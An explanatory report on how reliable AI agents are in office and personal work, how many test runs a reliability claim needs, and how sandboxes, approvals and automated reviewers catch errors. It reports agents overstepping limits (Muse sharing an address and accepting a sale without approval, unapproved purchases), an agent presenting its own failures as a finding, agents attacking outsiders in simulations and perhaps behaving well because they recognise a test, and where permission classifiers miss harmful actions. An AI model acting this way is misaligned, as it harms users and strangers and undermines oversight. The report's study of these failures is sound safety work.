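A more skilled agent won't necessarily attack outsiders more often. Mythos 5.1 attempted such attacks in 0.3% of AISI's simulated runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. If that 200-fold fall held in real work, it would outweigh almost any plausible gain in skill. But much of it could disappear if Mythos 5.1 behaved well mainly because it recognised the test. A security team can't tell from the score whether that happened, so it has good reason to let an agent confirm flaws only in an isolated copy of the software that can't reach anyone else's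 systems.

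## Delegated office and personal work

Delegated office and personal work usually ends with something that a real person receives, such as a message to a client or a restaurant. The agent can't test its work on the recipient first, as a security agent can test a suspected flaw on an isolated copy of a program.

Requests for this kind of work also leave much more unsaid than bug reports do. Someone who asks for a chart "in our usual style" may be unable to describe that style, and may realize they left out a requirement only when the finished chart violates it. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is an impression from use, not a measurement.

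Results are harder to check as well. Software can run a program's tests in minutes, but the only way to check a figure in a memo may be to reopen the files it came from. Suppose a job takes a person time $T$, checking the agent's version takes $c$, the agent succeeds with probability $s$, and the person redoes every failure. Delegating the job then takes $c + (1-s)T$ on average, which saves time only if

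$$s > \frac{c}{T}.$$

An agent that succeeds half the time is worth using for a one-hour job that takes ten minutes to check. If checking takes forty minutes, the user would be better off doing the job alone. These estimates assume that the check finds every failure, so they are optimistic about the agent's value.

Agents also act through their users' accounts. A bad draft wastes some time, but a sent email or a completed payment commits the user, and the recipient often can't tell that an agent was responsible.

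### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI, which publishes data and research on AI, tests agents on work its staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that all six models tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability.

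Epoch's October round, which tested slightly older models, illustrates what falling short means. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire, and one attempt per task with no human help.

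In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored AI models' outputs against the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it.

Agents may be meeting the easier items, so we can't conclude that they can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues found that agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

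That mistake is much worse than Fable 5.1's main failure in graphic design, a chart with too much information. Anyone who looks at the chart can see that it's cluttered, but a manager who read only the conclusions of Astra's experiment would believe something false.

Epoch's standard may also be stricter than it sounds. Managers send back people's drafts too, and the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human-written fixes that their projects had already merged. Scoring employees' first drafts with the same rubric would show how much of the 35% shortfall is specific to agents. Eleven tasks from one organisation are also a small sample.

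The average also leaves out some progress. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents master, the average could stay well below 100% while agents take over more of the work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a similar exercise from February 2026, in which AI failed every task. One article the AI wrote looked fine on the surface but had so many problems that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

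### Questions with one answer and projects with many requirements

Two tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, suggest how much the definition of the task matters. In the first, a model answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5%, if it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and 91%, if all the questions are equally hard and the attempts are independent.

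The other test, AA-Briefcase, sets projects that would take weeks, using thousands of Slack messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Newer models probably do better, but the gap between the two tests is too wide for the model's age to explain it fully. Meeting every criterion is also harder when a project has many of them. To meet ten independent criteria on 80% of projects, an agent would have to meet each one about 98% of the time.

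Weaker and stronger models also made different kinds of errors. The weaker ones missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while the stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. A better agent may therefore need a more careful reviewer, at least until its errors become rare enough to ignore.

Using another AI model as the reviewer only partly solves this. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a faked image that GPT-5.5 produced for a 3D design job. To notice the fake, a reviewer has to open the project and inspect the shapes in it, and a model that can't reliably operate the design software won't do that. OpenAI found that its automated grader for office work agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each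 other. That average gap is small, but an employer can infer little from it about how well the grader catches errors that require opening the file.

### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Tests like Epoch's are small because people have to grade the work. AI companies have far more data on the tasks their own staff give to agents. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures of any of them. In those figures, its agents still failed more than half of the tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

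TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's success rates for broad kinds of work: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Epoch, by contrast, found that agents did best at well-defined work such as coding. The results may differ because OpenAI's communication tasks were shorter and because an error in a summary is easier to overlook than a program that doesn't run.

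Naam argues that benchmarks badly overstate how well agents do real work, based on OpenAI's figures and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI come from these sources. Naam believes the gap between such figures and the benchmarks is growing.

Employees don't give agents a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If an agent's success rate rose from 50% to 70% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks rose from a quarter to three-quarters, its overall success rate would stay at 40%.

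| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | Share that are hard | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| After | 70% | 30% | 75% | 40% |

If an agent improved by 20 points on every task but staff also gave it harder work, the company's overall success rate might not change. The success rate could also overstate progress if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. At OpenAI, agents' daily running time per researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days. With an increase that large, the mix of delegated work has probably changed too.

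The mix of work also affects the 80% figure for any single month. If agents almost always fail at one kind of task, however short, and that kind makes up a quarter of a company's work, their overall success rate can't reach 80% at any length, even if they complete every other task. The 9- and 16-minute figures therefore depend on the two companies' workloads as well as their agents, and they don't show that OpenAI's agents are better than Google's.

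These replies weaken Naam's claim about growth more than the claim about the present. Google's chart covers only one period, so the evidence of slow growth comes from OpenAI alone, and changes in the tasks could explain some of it. But Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent can do an office job of that length unsupervised.

Agents can be very useful without being very dependable. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and ixbt.com reports a median answer of 40% of their team or 30% of their computing power. The staff work for the company that makes the agents, but they know where the agents fail. They can check results quickly and redo the bad ones, which many office managers can't.

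### Small errors in a document that many edits pass through

Checking is especially difficult when an agent edits the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a test that simulates long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, even the three leading models of the 19 tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the document.

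A loss of 25% over 20 interactions is about 1.4% per interaction, since $0.986^{20} \approx 0.75$. An editor who compared one version with the next might well miss a loss that small. Each edit starts from the damaged version, so the agent has no correct copy to return to and may build new material on the error. For example, if it deletes a row from a table of costs, it may later recalculate the total from the remaining rows, which would make the table look consistent.

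The models made sparse but severe errors, which changes how people should check for them. Suppose an agent has a one-in-seven chance of ruining a tenth of the document at each interaction and otherwise does no damage. The average loss is the same 1.4% per interaction, but a reviewer who checks three of the 20 interactions has a 63% chance of seeing no damage, even though the agent has less than a 5% chance of completing all 20 without causing any.

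Programmers face the same problem, but they can rerun old tests after every change. For a document, users could keep the original and have ordinary software compare every part the agent wasn't told to change. This would catch a row that disappeared while the agent was fixing a heading, but not a mistake inside a requested edit.

Giving the models tools didn't improve their results on DELEGATE-52. An independent comparison could still help, because it would run every time, while a tool helps only if the agent uses it. Larger documents, longer jobs and irrelevant files all made the damage worse. The models tested date from early 2026, so current ones may well corrupt less. The pattern of damage building up over a long job is more likely to last than the 25% figure, because even an error rate of 0.3% per interaction destroys a quarter of a document after about 100 interactions.

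### When agents delegate to other agents

Agents increasingly split long jobs among other agents, each of which starts with a brief that another agent wrote. A brief usually contains the task but can easily omit the reason for it, or a limit such as "don't contact the client before Friday". Uncertainty gets lost too. If one agent writes that revenue was "probably" $4.2 million and the next shortens this to "$4.2 million", the agent writing the final report has no reason to check the figure.

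Suppose a brief contains ten requirements, and each handover preserves each one with 97% probability. After three handovers, all ten are preserved only about 40% of the time. If every agent also receives the user's original request, each requirement has to get through only one handover, and all ten are preserved about 74% of the time.

In the UK AI Security Institute's replays of Claude Mythos 5, the agent continued from a summary of its own earlier work, and one explicit prohibition in that summary prevented most of the attacks. If a previous agent had known about such a limit and left it out of the handover, the next agent would have behaved as if the limit didn't exist.

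A team's structure determines whether errors grow or disappear. The table gives the chance of completing a four-stage job when each agent gets its stage right 90% of the time. These figures are calculations rather than measurements.

| Team | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| One agent per stage, no checking | 66% |
| A reviewer at each stage catches half the errors, and an agent fixes them | 81% |
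| Three agents do each stage and the majority wins, with independent errors | 89% |
| The same, but all three agents share half of the errors | 79% |

Voting is the best of these arrangements only if the agents make different mistakes. GPT-5's repeated bug fixes and GitHub's test of AI reviewers both suggest that agents often make the same ones. A single reviewer with new information, such as the original request or the source files, may therefore be more useful than two extra agents with the same brief.

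Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Calculations that assume agents make errors independently would not have predicted this.

Large teams can still do impressive work. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a working operating system that starts up on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The agents tested and reviewed the code as they went, and a computer that won't start is a clear sign of failure. An office team of 1,000 agents producing a market analysis would have no comparable sign that an early assumption was wrong. One success also doesn't show how often large teams would fail.

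### Purchases and messages that users didn't approve

Most personal agents do simpler jobs, but they do them with their users' names and money. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that within a day, a stranger was outside Robb's house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted the stranger's offer, given out Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

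Muse did not get Robb's agreement to the price, the pickup time or sharing the address, which a human assistant would have sought without being told to. The mistake also affected the buyer, who had never chosen to use an agent and made a wasted trip. An ordinary test might still count much of this as success, since Muse found a buyer and agreed a sale, and arranging a pickup requires an address at some point.

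Users and developers often put safeguards in the wrong place. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes Annica Benning, who asked an agent from the startup Instinct to suggest replacements for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent sent her an approval link, then bought a bikini with store credit, though she says she never approved it. The approval requirement applied only to credit cards. She couldn't cancel the order. Benning says the agent works perfectly 90% of the time.

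Shane Mac, a startup's chief executive, was more careful, giving one Grok Bot agent read-only access to his bank accounts and connecting a separate one to his company's Slack. The financial agent still confused chat groups with similar names and posted his account balances to the company Slack. Read-only access prevented it from moving money but not from sharing what it read.

Such failures date back to at least 2025, when Amanda Williamson, an AI director at Deloitte in New Zealand, asked Perplexity's agent to order the ingredients for a pavlova, expecting to approve the final order. NZ Herald's *Should you trust an AI agent to buy your shopping* reports that the agent tried to pay with a card saved on the shop's website and failed only because it had expired. OpenAI warned at the time that its ChatGPT Agent wouldn't always ask for confirmation when it should.

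Some cases are partly the user's fault. Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Andrew Lee, who founded the agent's maker, Tasklet, says in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that conflicting instructions can cause such problems. That may be true, but most people wouldn't think to tell an assistant not to spend $30,000, and Lee advises against using these agents for shopping yet.

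The user may also have to pay for an agent's mistake. Nametag's chief executive, Aaron Painter, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks treat a purchase by an authorised agent as the customer's responsibility. American Express has promised to cover eligible customers for errors by certain agents, and Kiplinger describes it as the only card provider to do so.

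These stories don't show how often personal agents fail, because successful tasks are rarely reported. Muse has more than 10 million accounts, so a serious mistake for just one user in 10,000 would affect over 1,000 people. ShellBench, a test with simulated emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, gives better evidence of how often agents fail. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, reports that agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. About one in ten attempts that got the right result also broke a safety requirement.

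On one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. On another, they overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. The top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, completed fewer than half of the tasks on all three runs.

ShellBench didn't test Muse, OpenAI's Dots or Anthropic's Claude Duet in the scaffolds customers use. This could matter a lot, because Meta's Muse Wonder Full model scored 56% in one scaffold and 38.1% in another. A consumer product might do better than either score if its developer has added good approval checks, or worse if those checks have gaps like the one that let Benning's agent spend her store credit.

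## How many test runs a reliability claim needs

If a personal agent has made 20 purchases without a mistake, that is fairly weak evidence that its owner can stop checking its work. An agent that fails one time in ten still has about a 12% chance of making 20 good purchases in a row. A company can use the same arithmetic to work out how many successes it needs to see before it can claim a particular success rate.

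### Counting runs and failures

If an agent succeeds with probability $r$ on each run and the runs are independent, it succeeds on all $n$ runs with probability $r^n$. Suppose an agent does succeed on all of them, and $r^n$ is at most 0.05. An agent with a success rate of $r$ or lower would have had at most a 5% chance of doing that, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is above $r$. The number of runs needed is

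$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r} \approx \frac{3}{1-r}.$$

If the tester allows up to $k$ failures, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer must be at most 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(1-r)^i\,r^{\,n-i} \le 0.05.$$

| Claimed success rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 runs | 22 | 30 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

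The tester has to decide before the test starts how many failures to allow. If a team plans 299 runs but will extend the test to 473 if it sees one failure, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The zero-failure test can also reject good agents. One that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. An agent whose success rate is only slightly above the claimed rate needs a much larger test, as *CORE-RL* (2026) points out for control software. For example, a tester needs about 2,700 runs to have an 80% chance of showing that an agent with a 96% success rate is above 95%. Accepting 90% confidence instead of 95% only reduces the number of failure-free runs needed for a claim of 95% reliability from 59 to about 45.

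### Tasks that take a person a day

A few hundred runs are practical for short tasks that software can grade. METR launches about 1,000 runs per evaluation and says that in theory they take about a day, though restarts and checks for cheating extend this to a week or two.

Day-long tasks take far more work to test because somebody has to write each one, and timing one person on each of 299 eight-hour tasks takes more than a year of work. Timing people on enough tasks for a 99.9% claim takes about 12 years. A company that doesn't need human times still has to grade the results, and at an hour each, 299 results would take an expert over seven weeks. Computing is probably a smaller problem than labor. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices in October 2026. If a day-long task cost a tenth of that, 299 runs would cost about $72,000.

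METR's January 2026 set has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. Passing all of them would support a claim of only about 91% reliability on tasks of that length.

This is a large part of why METR publishes no 99% horizon. METR (2026), a note by one of the researchers behind the original paper, estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, almost exactly the zero-failure figure. If the tasks were too similar, the test could miss the kind that agents fail in real use. Broken tasks matter just as much. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

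METR also expects that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. And it fits each agent's curve with only two parameters, so improving on very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon. A 99% horizon read from the same curve would be even less trustworthy. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the extrapolations range from 7 seconds to 10 minutes. Still, METR says in the note that some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate, because errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot.

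### More repeats or more tasks

It's tempting to reach 299 runs by giving an agent 30 tasks ten times each. But runs of the same task tend to have the same result, so the later ones add little. If $T$ tasks each get $m$ runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task, the test is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Tm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With $\rho = 0$ every run counts in full, and with $\rho = 1$ the repeats are worthless. However many repeats the tester adds, the total can't exceed $T/\rho$.

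In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding model attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83, always solved 10 and sometimes solved the other 35. The published variances imply a correlation of about 0.66 between runs of the same task, so the 1,024 runs gave about as much information as 182 independent runs. Four runs per task, half as many in total, would have given as much as 172. Another coding study, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), ran 36 tasks 13 times each. Those 468 runs gave as much information as 38 to 195 independent runs, depending on the model and the measure used, and the study concludes that only more tasks would have helped.

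Different tasks can also be near-copies of each other. METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families, so METR gives tasks in large families less weight and resamples whole families when it calculates confidence intervals. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that many benchmarks take their problems from only two to ten sources. An agent's results on 300 bugs from three software projects are weak evidence of how it will do on a fourth project.

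Repeated runs are still the right way to measure an agent's consistency and to compare two agents on a fixed set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Developers often report zero failures without making clear what kind of evidence they have. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared several such reports. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted different tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. A reported 0% is close to useless without the number of attempts, since even zero failures in 20 independent runs is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

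### Unfamiliar work and imperfect graders

A test with no failures supports a claim only about the kinds of work it included. If 5% of a company's jobs are of a kind the test left out, and the agent always fails them, it could pass all 299 runs and still fail one job in twenty. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured failure rate is a property of the whole test setup, including how testers choose the tasks and score the results. Changing the setup changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, similarly argued that nobody knew how to test ordinary software in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

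The number of runs needed also depends on how many failures the grader catches. If it catches 61%, about the share of critical bugs that the best single-model reviewer caught in GitHub's test, a claim of 99% reliability needs 490 clean runs instead of 299. That assumes the misses are random. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, such as an image that looks right but is fake, extra runs won't reveal it. Having the same grader rate the same work again doesn't help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. A grader can also wrongly reject good work. If it does so 1% of the time, a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a rejection.

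### When old evidence expires

Test results apply to a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions, and changing any of these can greatly change how the agent performs. Meta's Muse Wonder Full did far better on everyday tasks in one scaffold than in another. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent than GPT-5.6 Sol but could solve fewer business tasks.

New permissions are a special case because they make new failures possible. An agent that has never had write access to the live database couldn't have deleted it, so its clean record is no evidence that it won't do so once it has that access.

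Fixing a fault weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the new version for a long time without failures.

The higher the reliability claimed for an agent, the less its old test results can support the claim after an update. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an update makes an agent fail one job in ten. This risk alone adds 0.2 percentage points to the expected failure rate, which is twice the 0.1% that a 99.9% reliability claim allows. It hardly matters for an 80% claim. So a company that relies on very high reliability has to retest after changes that other users could reasonably ignore.

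One easy precaution is to turn every incident into a permanent test, as *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends, and rerun the whole collection after each change. This is good at catching old failures that return. But the collection isn't a random sample of the agent's work, so passing 300 of these tests doesn't establish a 99% success rate.

### Very rare failures

Safety engineers ran into these limits long before there were AI agents. In another 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait an average of 114 years.

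Engineers can instead fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six fixes. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The last bugs take so long to find because the common ones appear early, leaving the rare ones.

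Systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. Some agents have part of this advantage, since a company can run thousands of simulated refund requests in a day. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For most office work, this checking limits how fast a company can test an agent.

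Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning. If you start with no knowledge of a system and watch it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

Most agents don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. A company can realistically test whether an agent gets 99% of refunds right, perhaps even 99.9%. The old limits on testing apply to rare and severe failures, such as deleting a live database. Showing that this happens less than once in a million tasks would take about three million runs without a deletion.

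Kaur calculates how strongly a safety test of 520 prompts with no harmful outputs favours one rate of harmful output over a rate twice as high. If the two rates are 0.5% and 1%, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower one by almost 14. If they are 0.05% and 0.1%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. So a test that gives good evidence about common failures can be nearly useless for rare ones.

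### Evidence that doesn't come from counting runs

A developer's track record helps a little. If their last ten products all met their targets and you know nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula $(n+1)/(n+2)$, with $n = 10$, gives a 92% chance that the next one will too. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they note that software engineers have no good measure of similarity. Adding a clean test to a good track record raises confidence further, but not dramatically.

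A formal proof can cover very many cases at once. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that it takes three billion clean runs to show a failure rate below one in a billion. If a proof covers 99.9% of the inputs the program will meet, testers need only three million clean runs on the rest to support the same claim. It's hard to see how anyone could prove that an agent will send a client the right email, because there is no formal description of what that email should be. Proofs are more promising for the ordinary software around an agent, such as a payment tool that must refuse anything over $100. Even then, the proof applies to a description of the system, which may not match the real system.

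Testers can also deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In one of Kaur's illustrative examples, skilled attackers can make 90% of unsafe models misbehave but only 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would in the 0.1% case. Testers have to know both percentages to calculate this.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so measuring their rate takes fewer runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording the prohibited actions that an agent attempted but a safeguard blocked. If an agent attempts a prohibited action in one of every 1,000 tasks and the safeguard stops 99% of attempts, about one task in 100,000 ends in a prohibited action. A tester can measure the rate of attempts with several thousand runs. The safeguard's 99% success rate needs a separate test, and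 the attempts that get past a safeguard are probably unlike those it stops.

Supervised use tests the agent on the company's own tasks, so the tests resemble the real work. If people check 50 results a day, they will have checked 3,000 after 60 working days, enough to support a claim of 99.9% reliability if they find no failures. They have to count every error they correct as a failure and keep checking carefully when almost everything is right, which people are bad at. A company that gives its agent ten jobs a day would need 300 working days to collect the same evidence, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

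## Permissions, approval and recovery while an agent works

The main reply to concerns about unreliable agents is that a fallible agent can be acceptable if something prevents, catches or undoes its errors. Employers already rely on fallible people on this basis. Such safeguards also ease the problem of testing for rare errors. A company that can't show that its agent tries to delete the live database less than once in a million tasks may still be able to show that any such attempt would fail, or that it could restore the data within an hour.

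| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment (sandbox) | Changes and connections outside a set area | Damage inside that area |
| Minimal permissions | Anything the agent's account can't do | Misuse of access the job requires |
| Human approval | Actions a person recognises as harmful | Harm the request doesn't reveal, and requests people approve by habit |
| Automated review | Actions a model recognises as harmful | Actions the user only seems to have authorised, and actions that skip review |
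| Spending limit | Losses above the limit | Bad purchases below it |
| Backup and rollback | Lasting damage to files and databases | Effects on anyone outside the system |

### Isolation, permissions and spending limits

Codex's default sandbox lets the agent read files, edit one chosen area and run local commands, with no network access. Anything else needs approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give figures from OpenAI's own use in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. But commands inside the sandbox run without review, so an agent could ruin a week of unsaved work there.

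Sandboxes are also inconvenient. Anthropic notes that each new capability has to be configured and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Users respond by loosening the rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it can write. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

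Narrow permissions can block an error even if nobody notices it. When someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full administrative control. An automated reviewer caught this, but the error would have been blocked without a reviewer if the agent's account had been unable to grant that role.

A spending limit is the simplest safeguard. A limit of $100 a day would have stopped the agent that booked a $30,000 speaking slot, though the agent could still have wasted $90 every day. The limit also has to cover every payment method, unlike the approval rule that applied to credit cards but not to store credit.

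### People approving single actions

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's figures from March 2026, and 97% according to its figures from August. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless. Users were more critical of the plans Claude presented, rejecting 39% of them.

An experiment commissioned by Anthropic provides much better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

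The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they probably cared less than a developer would. Anthropic was also about to promote an alternative to human approval. For both reasons, the low overall rate may be too pessimistic. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were as low at the start as at the end.

### Automated review of proposed actions

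Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, has another model approve or block actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. For most other actions, a classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or tool output, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reasons about those. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

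The miss rates vary greatly. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the only independent test of auto mode in the table. The figures from Trębacz and colleagues are for the similar reviewer in Codex.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Anthropic, March: 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | |
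| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic actions that go too far | 9.7% | |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous tasks | 81% | 31.9% of reviewed actions |
| Anthropic, August: the testers' dangerous commands | 11% | |

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. More than a third of the resulting actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. Even among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70% of the harmful ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these requests are unlike normal use, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so the study's overall miss rate of 81% is a poor estimate of the rate in normal use.

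It does identify the weak point, though, and Anthropic's review of its own misses supports this. The classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is also imprecise because it represents only about nine misses. The true rate could be roughly 8% to 30%.

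Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with malicious text succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the same attacks succeeded against its latest models without a reviewer, so the test provides very little evidence about what auto mode adds. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Willison wants more independent confirmation, which seems reasonable.

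Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is good advice only if they review far more carefully than the testers did.

### Judging effects instead of commands

A reviewer who reads only the command can't always tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes a folder of temporary files, but in another, a line in the project's configuration makes it delete the source code and its history.

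The Caper system saves a snapshot before each command, then runs the command in a sandbox with no network connection. It gives a reviewing model a short report of which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and what the command tried to contact. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. Each task was paired with a harmless version that used an identical command, and Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. Without the report of effects, the same reviewing model blocked 62% of the harmless versions, so it mostly could not distinguish them from the harmful ones.

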